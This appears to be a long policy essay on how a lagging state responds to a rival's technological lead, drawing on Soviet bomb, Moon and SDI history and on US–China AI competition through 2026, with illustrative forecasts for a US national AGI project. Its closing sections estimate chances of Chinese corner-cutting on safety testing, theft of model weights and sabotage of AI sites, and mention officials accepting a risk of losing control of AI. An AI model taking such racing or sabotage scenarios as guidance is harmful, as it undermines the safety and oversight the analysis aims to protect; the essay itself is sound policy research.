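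The Soviet Union launched its first space station, Salyut, in 1971. Its Moon rocket failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. Siddiqi describes a huge rise in spending on the lunar programme after 1970, although the totals in the same article suggest that annual spending in 1971 and 1972 was at most about 30 percent higher than in the previous five years. The programme had cost 2.4 billion rubles by January 1973, and in May 1974 Ustinov and other senior officials decided to end it. RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket* puts the final cost at about 4 billion rubles and gives several reasons for the decision. The officials had lost faith in the engines, the head of the Academy of Sciences said the Moon was no longer a scientific priority, and the Americans had stopped going there.

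Losing the race to the Moon did not make the Soviet Union less competitive in space. It did give up on the Moon, but only about five years after losing, and it also put much of its effort into a related race that it could still win. Soviet leaders then decided to copy the American Space Shuttle, which they increasingly saw as a military threat.

### Answering Star Wars cheaply

Some Americans believe that SDI exhausted the Soviet Union by forcing it into a contest it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has long felt that SDI played some role in ending the Cold War and the Soviet Union, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Physics Today's *The strategic offense initiative* points out that people writing about SDI have relied almost exclusively on American sources, which weakens much of this debate.

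The best Soviet evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Party's secretary for the defence industry. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to reconstruct two stages in the Soviet response to Star Wars. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, meant to create a technological base by 1995. The programmes were an attempt to match the Americans, but they consisted mostly of existing projects. The defence industry had bundled these together to get more money, even though a Soviet expert commission had concluded that prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

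The second stage followed the failed summit at Reykjavik in October 1986, where the Soviet Union offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later, Soviet leaders asked for ways to defeat an American defence rather than copy it. By July 1987 they had a detailed list that relied mostly on proven and relatively inexpensive technology. Missiles could burn their fuel faster, spin to spread a laser's heat, or give the defence more targets by releasing decoys or carrying several second stages. Ground-launched weapons could attack the defence's satellites. Work on the most prominent Soviet laser spacecraft had stopped by that September.

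Podvig finds no evidence that the Soviet response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) substantially increased the burden on the Soviet economy. The expensive projects predated SDI, and most of the others stayed on paper. SDI also did not discourage the Soviet Union from investing in missiles. The Soviet Union started several programmes to help missiles get through a defence, and Russia tested a gliding warhead from one of them again in 2004.

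In 1987 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for limits on SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. A believer in the exhaustion theory could call this a surrender. Podvig thinks the countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to make a deal. If so, the laggard agreed to cuts because it no longer feared the lead, which is the opposite of the mechanism Aschenbrenner describes. Kataev's papers are better evidence about weapons programmes than about the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's private fears, so they cannot completely settle the question. SDI also never produced a working shield, so nobody knows whether cheap countermeasures would have been enough against one.

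### What second place was worth

The value of finishing second explains much of the difference between the Soviet responses to American leads in the nuclear and Moon races. A Soviet bomb made attacking the Soviet Union far more dangerous for the United States, even though the United States had built one first and, for much of the 1950s, had a stockpile about ten times as large. A second Moon landing would have given the Soviet Union little beyond rock samples, since it had already lost the race.

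Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 and that completing the project costs another 20. These illustrative numbers show when a laggard should continue.

| Situation | Chance of finishing first | Value of finishing second | Average gain from continuing, after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moon, before Apollo 11 | 30% | 5 | 13.5 |
| Moon, after Apollo 11 | 0% | 5 | −15 |
| Bomb, after Hiroshima | 0% | 60 | 40 |

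In the case of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the laggard had a third option besides racing or giving up, which was to build a countermeasure. If a countermeasure costing 5 could protect the laggard as well as a copy of the frontrunner's system worth 60, the laggard would gain 55 and should choose it over matching the frontrunner.

By this reasoning, the Soviet Union should have cancelled its Moon landing programme in 1969. It delayed partly because Ustinov judged the loss against earlier Soviet triumphs. "We are first everywhere, except the Moon", he told the designers, which fits prospect theory's account of a leader used to winning. Questioning a decision of the Party's Central Committee was also dangerous, and the designers hoped to achieve a new first by outdoing Apollo. Pride affected the nuclear race too. Holloway says that after the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leaders decided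 to match the number of American weapons, mainly so that the Americans would treat them as equals.

AGI would resemble the bomb if a second system could protect its owner against the first, and would be more like the Moon landing if the winner could stop the loser from finishing or using its own. But the Soviet Union gave up on the Moon when second place was worth little and losing was bearable. If an American lead were decisive enough to make a Chinese AGI worthless, losing would be harder for China to bear than losing the Moon race was for the Soviet Union.

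### Why these cases cannot settle the question

The three cases are a small sample, and in all of them the Soviet Union trailed the United States during the Cold War. Stalin could impose hardships that few governments could survive imposing, so his crash programme may have been more than a typical laggard would attempt. It is less clearly beyond China, which is also a one-party state and is far richer than the Soviet Union was in 1945.

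A bigger problem is how people choose historical examples. Mateusz picked the bomb and the space race to illustrate rivals reacting, so both cases contain a strong reaction. A government that responds to a rival's lead by spending its money on something else leaves much less for historians to write about. Wartime Germany chose not to make a serious attempt at a bomb, but this doesn't show how a state responds to a rival's lead, because German physicists did not know that the Americans were ahead. Their leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima.

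A fairer test would start from a list made before the results were known, such as one that Gordin mentions. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz considered what it would take for six countries to build atomic weapons: the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland. Only the first three ever did, which is a much lower rate of racing than the famous cases suggest. But the other three were not competing with the United States for power, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty later gave them other reasons to abstain. China built its bomb in 1964, when it was much poorer than the United States and almost two decades behind.

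## How China has responded to the US lead in AI since 2022

AI competition since 2022 is a more direct test than the Soviet cases, because the laggard is China itself. It is still a rough test, because the United States tried to slow China down throughout the period and AI became far more valuable to everyone. China's total effort probably grew, but part of it moved from building models to building chips.

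### The measured gap and China's effort

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. By that measure, the world's best model has been American since 2023. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The table shows the US lead alongside China's behaviour. "Epoch points" are the difference between the scores of the best American and best Chinese models on Epoch AI's scale. The investment figures come from successive editions of Stanford University's AI Index. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports the latest figures.

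| Date | Shock | Gap | Private AI investment that year (US, China) | Chinese policy and spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | US chip controls, then ChatGPT | No comparable figure | $47bn, $13bn | National computing network begins |
| 2023 | Tighter chip controls | 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May | $67bn, $8bn | First rules for public chatbots |
| 2024 | Controls on advanced memory | No comparable figure | $109bn, $9bn | State chip fund of 344bn yuan ($48bn) |
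| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | 3 Epoch points | See next row | See next row |
| December 2025 | US blocks, then allows, sales of some Nvidia chips | 9 Epoch points | $286bn, $12bn | Alibaba plans to spend 380bn yuan ($53bn) over three years; 800,000 Huawei AI chips |
| Spring 2026 | New American models | 2.7% in March; eight months in April | Not yet published | DeepSeek releases V4 |
| December 2026 | More American models; controls on rented computing | 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index | Not yet published | 1.5 million Huawei AI chips expected for the year |

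Estimates of the gap vary widely. The 2.7 percent figure comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Harder tests show a wider gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank.

Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that every Chinese model had dropped out of the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index by 8 December. The best of them, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and long autonomous tasks. But the last six points came in little more than a month, as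 the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

A gap measured in points can also change differently from one measured in months. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been advancing by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the nine-point gap of December 2025 equaled between seven and eight months of progress. The best American score then rose 20 points in a year, from 154 in November 2025 to 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights, the strongest of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones by eight points on average since January 2026, but by only four months.

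### Chip controls and ChatGPT

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that the restrictions were aimed at advanced AI, which needs enormous computing power, rather than at chips themselves. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later.

Private investment in Chinese AI fell by about 40 percent in 2023, the only clear fall in the table. This looks like discouragement, but investors had other reasons to leave, including Beijing's earlier crackdown on internet companies and the withdrawal of foreign funds. The figure leaves out most state money and what large companies spend from their own budgets.

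The Chinese state increased its efforts. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, was about as large as the first two phases together. The government launched its national computing network, East Data West Compute, in February 2022, eight months before the US export controls, so the network is weaker evidence of a response to them. Hanso (2025) counts 633 hyperscale and large data centres in China by 2023, a year into the plan.

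China also regulated AI while it was far behind. From August 2023, companies had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, which delayed releases. The government was therefore not putting speed above everything else. But the rules mostly concern political content, so they are poor evidence about how Chinese laboratories handle dangerous capabilities.

### DeepSeek's R1

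DeepSeek is an AI company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 scored only about three points below OpenAI's o1 on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-4, which scored far lower. According to Gul, DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares.

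Chinese effort rose after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend more on cloud computing and AI over three years than it had in the previous ten. Stanford counted 50 notable American AI models and 30 Chinese ones (Caixin Global, 2026), compared with 15 Chinese ones in its previous edition. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and concluded that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at China's own frontier. This fits the contest models in which competitors work harder when the laggard catches up. American private investment rose even faster, from $109 billion to $286 billion.

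More Chinese companies were racing, but their training runs were hardly growing. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Its estimates for the main models that Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot released with open weights later in 2025 are all between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10^24. By February 2025, xAI had trained Grok 3 with about 90 times as many operations as R1. These estimates leave out failed experiments and the computing that companies use to serve customers, so total Chinese use of computing may have grown much faster.

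RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), published three months after R1, forecast that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. The forecast about computing power was right, but the accuracy of the forecast about models depends on the measure. The gap almost closed on Arena but tripled on Epoch AI's scale.

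### Chips that China could have bought

American chip policy then changed several times. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. It allowed them again that summer, and Chinese regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell its more powerful H200 to China. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not moving in September 2026.

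By discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips, Beijing accepted a handicap now to give Chinese chip makers more customers. That makes sense for a government planning for a long competition, whereas a laggard that only wanted to close the gap quickly would have bought every H20 it could. The shift toward Chinese chips also shows in production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026.

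On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the computing that Chinese companies can rent abroad. According to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data centres anywhere in the world also need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule is too recent to have changed Chinese budgets.

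### The American models of 2026

Some Chinese developers had become pessimistic by January 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

Chinese developers have kept building new models despite the US lead. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the same month that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI announced GPT-5.5. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for autonomous programming tasks, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found the model well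 below the newest frontier models at hacking.

Developers who thought they would probably lose did not stop. A 20 percent chance of winning a very large prize may be worth a lot of effort, and second place in AI still earns money. Nobody knows yet how they will respond to the much wider gap that appeared in November and December. CFR suggests the gap may keep growing because American companies now use AI to speed up the development of their next models.

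### Did the controls provoke China into self-reliance?

One reading is that American pressure made China try harder, especially at making chips. The best evidence is that Huawei redesigned its products around the parts it could still get. AI chips normally need high-bandwidth memory, fast memory stacked beside the processor, which US export controls made scarce in China. Epoch AI thinks Huawei therefore gave one version of its Ascend 950 a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories could supply, and designed the chip for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. Huawei also links 384 chips into one system to make up for each chip's weakness.

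Meituan, best known for food delivery, reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has cost about $6.4 billion, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that this will reach $13.3 billion by early 2028.

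China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and set up its first national chip fund in 2014. Much of its recent chip output also relied on foreign parts, since Huawei's leading 2025 chip contained processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, which the company had stockpiled or smuggled. US export controls probably sped up an existing policy. They may also have diverted money from training runs to memory factories.

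### Or did they slow China down?

The opposite reading is that China's effort would have grown anyway after ChatGPT, and the controls reduced what that effort could achieve. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supported this reading in a 2024 interview, saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

China's computing capacity has grown quickly, but its share of the world total has fallen. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection by the research firm IDC that implies growth of about 39 percent a year from 2025 to 2028. Worldwide, the computing capacity added each year has been about 2.5 times the amount added the year before. Epoch AI estimates that the share of the leading AI chips' computing power owned by Chinese companies had fallen to just over 5 percent by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

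Huawei cannot fill the gap soon. Its 2026 output of 1.5 million chips is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. CFR argues for keeping the controls because selling China three million H200s would have given it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have equaled more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate, since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100.

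The raffle model from earlier shows why rising Chinese spending doesn't refute this reading. Epoch AI's figures imply that a Chinese company pays about 3.4 times as much for a given amount of arithmetic with Huawei's newest chip as with Nvidia's B300. In the model, that handicap cuts a laggard's spending by 30 percent and the computing it gets by 79 percent, but a 42 percent increase in the value of the prize would bring spending back to where it started. The value of AI has surely risen by more than that since 2022, so the controls could have discouraged China as the theory predicts even while its budgets went up. The cost ratio is uncertain because Epoch AI had to assume Huawei's price. It also depends on the measure used, since the two chips cost about the same for a given memory speed.

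On this reading, it is hard to explain why Chinese models did not fall further behind. China had a twentieth to a tenth of the world's AI computing, yet its models stayed about seven months behind American ones for three years. Efficient engineering, distillation and smuggled chips are possible explanations. The controls may also take several years to slow China's progress, in which case the widening gap of late 2026 could be their delayed effect. However, faster American progress would also have widened the gap without them.

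### Or was China never racing for AGI?

A third reading is that Beijing mainly wants to use AI and doesn't see itself as racing to AGI. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. If this reading is right, the US lead has neither discouraged China nor made it race harder, because China was spending on using AI instead.

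The view that China cares more about using AI in industry than about leading the field describes the government better than the companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has named AGI as the company's goal, and DeepSeek would have little need to chase the newest American models every few months if it only wanted to help factories. Beijing also cares about leading. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

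Adoption also depends on good, cheap models. According to Huxiu's article, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 costs an average of $5.08 per task, compared with $1.01 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 15 points higher. A government that cared only about adoption would want its companies to use the cheaper and better model. If it insists on Chinese models, it must also value independence from the United States, which gives it a reason to stay close to the frontier even without hope of reaching AGI first.

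All three readings are probably partly right. The state pushed for adoption and for domestic chips, a few companies aimed at AGI, and the controls limited how far those companies could go.

### Why the record cannot settle it

Nobody can observe how China would have responded to the same American lead without the controls, or to the same controls without ChatGPT. Other countries are poor comparisons. Japan and France also trail the United States in AI, but neither fears American dominance as Beijing does, and neither faces an embargo. The first two shocks also came so close together that anything China did in 2023 could be a response to either.

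Chinese effort may also be a response to the gap, but it certainly changes the gap's size. When a small gap coincides with high spending, as in 2025, the spending may have produced the small gap.

Outsiders cannot see all of China's AI spending. The Stanford comparison of $286 billion with $12 billion covers only private investment, and CIW's article warns that state guidance funds, through which Chinese governments invest in companies, complicate it. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their figures for Chinese computing as a lower bound and leave China out of their chart of planned AI clusters because they know too little about its projects. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that the US government cannot know how China uses the computing it rents without rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. If hidden state spending made up for the fall in private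 investment in 2023, the table's only apparent case of discouragement would disappear.

China has kept competing in AI despite trailing the US for four years, usually by more than half a year and with far less computing power. This rules out a simple version of the claim that falling behind makes a country give up. Advocates of a national project can fairly answer that they have a much wider lead in mind, and that for most of this time Chinese leaders could read that they had almost caught up.

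### The talks of 2026

President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Stan reports that they discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs.

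The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, came three days after the new chip rule. China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), but Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

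Xi's courting of Trump could look like a laggard trying to negotiate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), thinks China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's best option for doing so. A government with less to lose might have retaliated before the summit instead of welcoming Trump warmly at the airport. US pressure on chips has probably made Beijing more eager to talk.

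But China wants access to chips from the talks, which would help it keep competing. None of these accounts mentions an offer to limit China's own AI programme. China also still had something to bargain with, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. Xi's interest in joint safety work also predates the latest gap. He launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in November 2024 he agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

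The timing also fits badly. The talks began in May, and by June Chinese models were closing in on American ones by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure. If the gap influenced the talks at all, it may have encouraged them by being narrow, since laboratory players also cooperated more readily when they started level. Washington has not made the offer that Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe, so nobody knows how Beijing would answer. The G20 summit in Miami in December could be the leaders' first meeting since Chinese models fell out of the top ten.

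## Forecasting the response to a US national AGI project

A forecast of China's response has to start with the United States, because a national AGI project might not widen the US lead. If it did, the US government would have to decide whether to use the lead for safety and whether to share any of the benefits with China. Both decisions would change what Chinese leaders expect to lose.

### Would the project widen the lead?

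A merged project could widen the American lead, mainly by pooling the computing power of several companies. Forethought accepts that this would speed up the best American project, and that the United States would then have less reason to race and more time to pause later. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer new ideas. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently than the Americans did, or try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan.

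Forethought's best guess, in which it has little confidence, is that a merger would intensify racing between the two countries and would not significantly raise the chance of the United States reaching AGI first. Its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising AGI development would be good.

Suppose the lead is nine months and both countries now advance at the same speed, set to 1. The table shows how much the lead after two years, in months of progress at today's speed, depends on China's reaction.

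| American speed | Chinese speed | Lead after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1 | 21 months |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 15 months |
| 1.1 | 1.25 | 5 months |
| 2.2 | 1 | 38 months |

In the third row, bureaucracy uses up most of the gain from pooling and China speeds up, so the project shrinks the US lead instead of widening it. To build a three-year lead in two years, the United States would have to more than double its speed, even if China did not speed up.

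Doubling the speed of AI progress is possible but may not require a national project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is already progressing about twice as fast as it did historically. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors now expect that sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather have its research done by AI systems alone than by the world's best human researchers working without AI. A national project that spent 2027 passing laws, merging companies and building data centres might begin work after that point.

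A merger could make AI safer even if it did not widen the lead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

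In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and makes it safer if there are few firms but more dangerous if there are many. A national project that merged the American companies and gave them more money could therefore make AGI safer. But dozens of Chinese companies would still be competing, and a project created to beat them might not spend the extra money on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find benefits in a public project that is cautious by design, which is not what most advocates of a national AGI project are asking for.

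*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, the harm that a developer's risks do to others, and the contest with rivals. Merging the American companies into one project mainly affects the contest, and only the part between those companies. The project's managers could be just as impatient as the companies were, and most of the harm from an accident would still fall on other people.

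### Would Washington spend the lead?

A lead makes AI safer only if the frontrunner gives some of it up. Anthropic provided a small test of this in November 2026. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

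StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 15 percent of a nine-month lead. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 1 percent of that lead. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continued, so the company gave up much less than six weeks of its lead.

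Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The table gives median estimates of the delay, assuming developers apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The first two columns of delays come from Lifland. The last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's latest model.

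| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Still, a 126-day delay would use up almost half of a nine-month lead if China kept its present speed. It would be far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

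Politics may keep a national project from using even a wide lead to pause. Forethought points out that if beating China is one of the reasons for the project, its leaders will find it harder to justify a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow down but rejects stopping, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a frontrunner whose technology is too far ahead of safety research never pauses, because waiting for safety to catch up would not be worthwhile. The projects whose safety research is furthest behind may therefore be the least willing to pause.

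### Could China be paid to stop?

The United States could offer China technology in exchange for not racing, as in the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe. In their model, two states accumulate discoveries, and each new discovery at the frontier has a fixed chance of being the transformative AI that ends the race. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the frontrunner hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

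When ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that a laggard would do research whatever its chance of winning, a bargain is possible only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In Stafford and Trager's main example, the loser of the race suffers four times as much as the winner gains.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Frontrunner | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
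| 1 | Prefers to race | Willing to share | Race |
| 2 | Willing to stop | Willing to share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Willing to stop | Refuses to share | Race |

In the example, a laggard three discoveries behind would take a deal, but the frontrunner no longer fears it enough to offer one. Each discovery has a one in ten chance of ending the race. If ten discoveries would take the frontrunner two years, a gap of two discoveries is about five months and a gap of three is about seven. A nine-month American lead would then be too wide for a bargain. This conversion is rough, and other values in the model allow a bargain over a wider range of gaps.

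Higher stakes make this bargain easier to reach, but they also make a laggard race harder if there is no bargain. If the loser's suffering in Stafford and Trager's model is cut from 4 to 1, no gap produces a deal. The laggard would agree to stop even when it was only slightly behind, but the frontrunner would not find a race harmful enough to compensate the laggard for stopping. A frontrunner that greatly fears accidents may compensate even a hopeless laggard, since every laggard that stops research removes a source of accidents.

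The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the theory some support. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that simply barred other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some scholars do not see the treaty as such a bargain.

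For AI, the bargain has two practical problems. One is that the laggard could continue its research in secret. Stafford and Trager find that a deal can survive even if nobody monitors the laggard, provided that transformative AI is still a long way off or that accidents are likely or very costly. If Lifland and his co-authors are right about 2027, transformative AI is close, and a short period of cheating could be enough to reach it first. The other is American policy. Stafford and Trager count not imposing export controls as a form of sharing, whereas Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls.

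A joint slowdown is an alternative to paying China to stop, but secrecy makes it fragile too. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The table applies their formula to illustrative values to show how long each side could hide its newest models before an agreement broke down. In this example, safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development. A year of full-speed progress multiplies a developer's earnings by 2.7, the same progress by its rival cuts those earnings by about 60 percent, and developers discount future earnings by 20 percent a year.

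| Yearly risk of disaster once AI outruns safety research | Longest hidden period a joint slowdown can survive |
| --- | --- |
| 6% | Under 2 months |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 18% | 23 months |

A national AGI project that kept its models secret for a year would rule out a joint slowdown in the first two rows. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the period of secrecy. China would have to trust those evaluators, and the United States would need similar evaluators in Chinese laboratories.

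### Rehearsing the announcement of a rival's project

RAND has tested how people advising a government might react to news of a rival's crash programme. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants played senior US officials in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company said it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for direct government support. The participants had to advise the President on how to respond.

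Participants had trouble judging whether either technical claim was true. Many of their proposals would have sped up American AI, such as capital investment, looser energy regulations and access to government data, some of it classified. How far they would go depended on whether they thought reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought so wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures, and were more open to steps that could make relations with China less stable. Participants who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

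If officials in Beijing reasoned the same way, an American project would pressure them to speed up, and how strongly would depend on how decisive they thought AGI would be. But the exercise put its participants on the side that was ahead, so none of them had to decide, as a laggard would, whether to give up. They also only had to discuss a crisis for a few hours, which is much easier than finding $200 billion.

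### A forecast for three leads

Suppose the United States starts a national AGI project and ends up three months, one year or three years ahead of China, and Chinese leaders know roughly how big the lead is. The forecast covers the next two years and compares each case with a world that has no project and a nine-month lead. The numbers below are illustrative judgements, set out so that readers can replace any they disagree with.

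Effort is the easiest part of the response to calculate. As in the raffle model, it rises in proportion to the stakes and falls as the gap widens. Kassab and Xie's range of 35 to 68 percent of the effort in an even race suggests multiplying effort by 0.65 for a one-year lead and 0.35 for a three-year lead. The multipliers for three-month and nine-month leads are 0.9 and 0.7. The stakes start at 1 and rise with the lead.

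| Case | Effort at this gap, compared with a level race | Stakes | Chinese effort, compared with no project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No project, nine months | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Three months | 0.90 | 1.2 | 1.54 |
| One year | 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.39 |
| Three years | 0.35 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

A three-year US lead discourages China about as much as it frightens it, so China puts in about as much effort as it would have otherwise. These estimates could easily be wrong by half, and the first two rows of the full forecast allow for that. The columns do not add up to 100 because several outcomes can happen together.

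| Outcome within two years | Three-month lead | One-year lead | Three-year lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort at least 10% higher than with no project | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Effort at least 10% lower | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| A leading Chinese developer clearly cuts safety testing | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| China steals the weights of a leading American model | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| Chinese sabotage or attack stops a major American AI site for a week | 5% | 10% | 15% |
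| China withdraws from the race | 3% | 8% | 12% |

**Corner-cutting** is most likely when the race is close, since a small gain in speed could then decide it. It remains likely when the lead is one year, because the laggard may still be able to win by deploying an unsafe system early. Rendall and colleagues argue that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. If the lead were three years, fewer gambles would pay off, but those that Chinese leaders did take might be more desperate.

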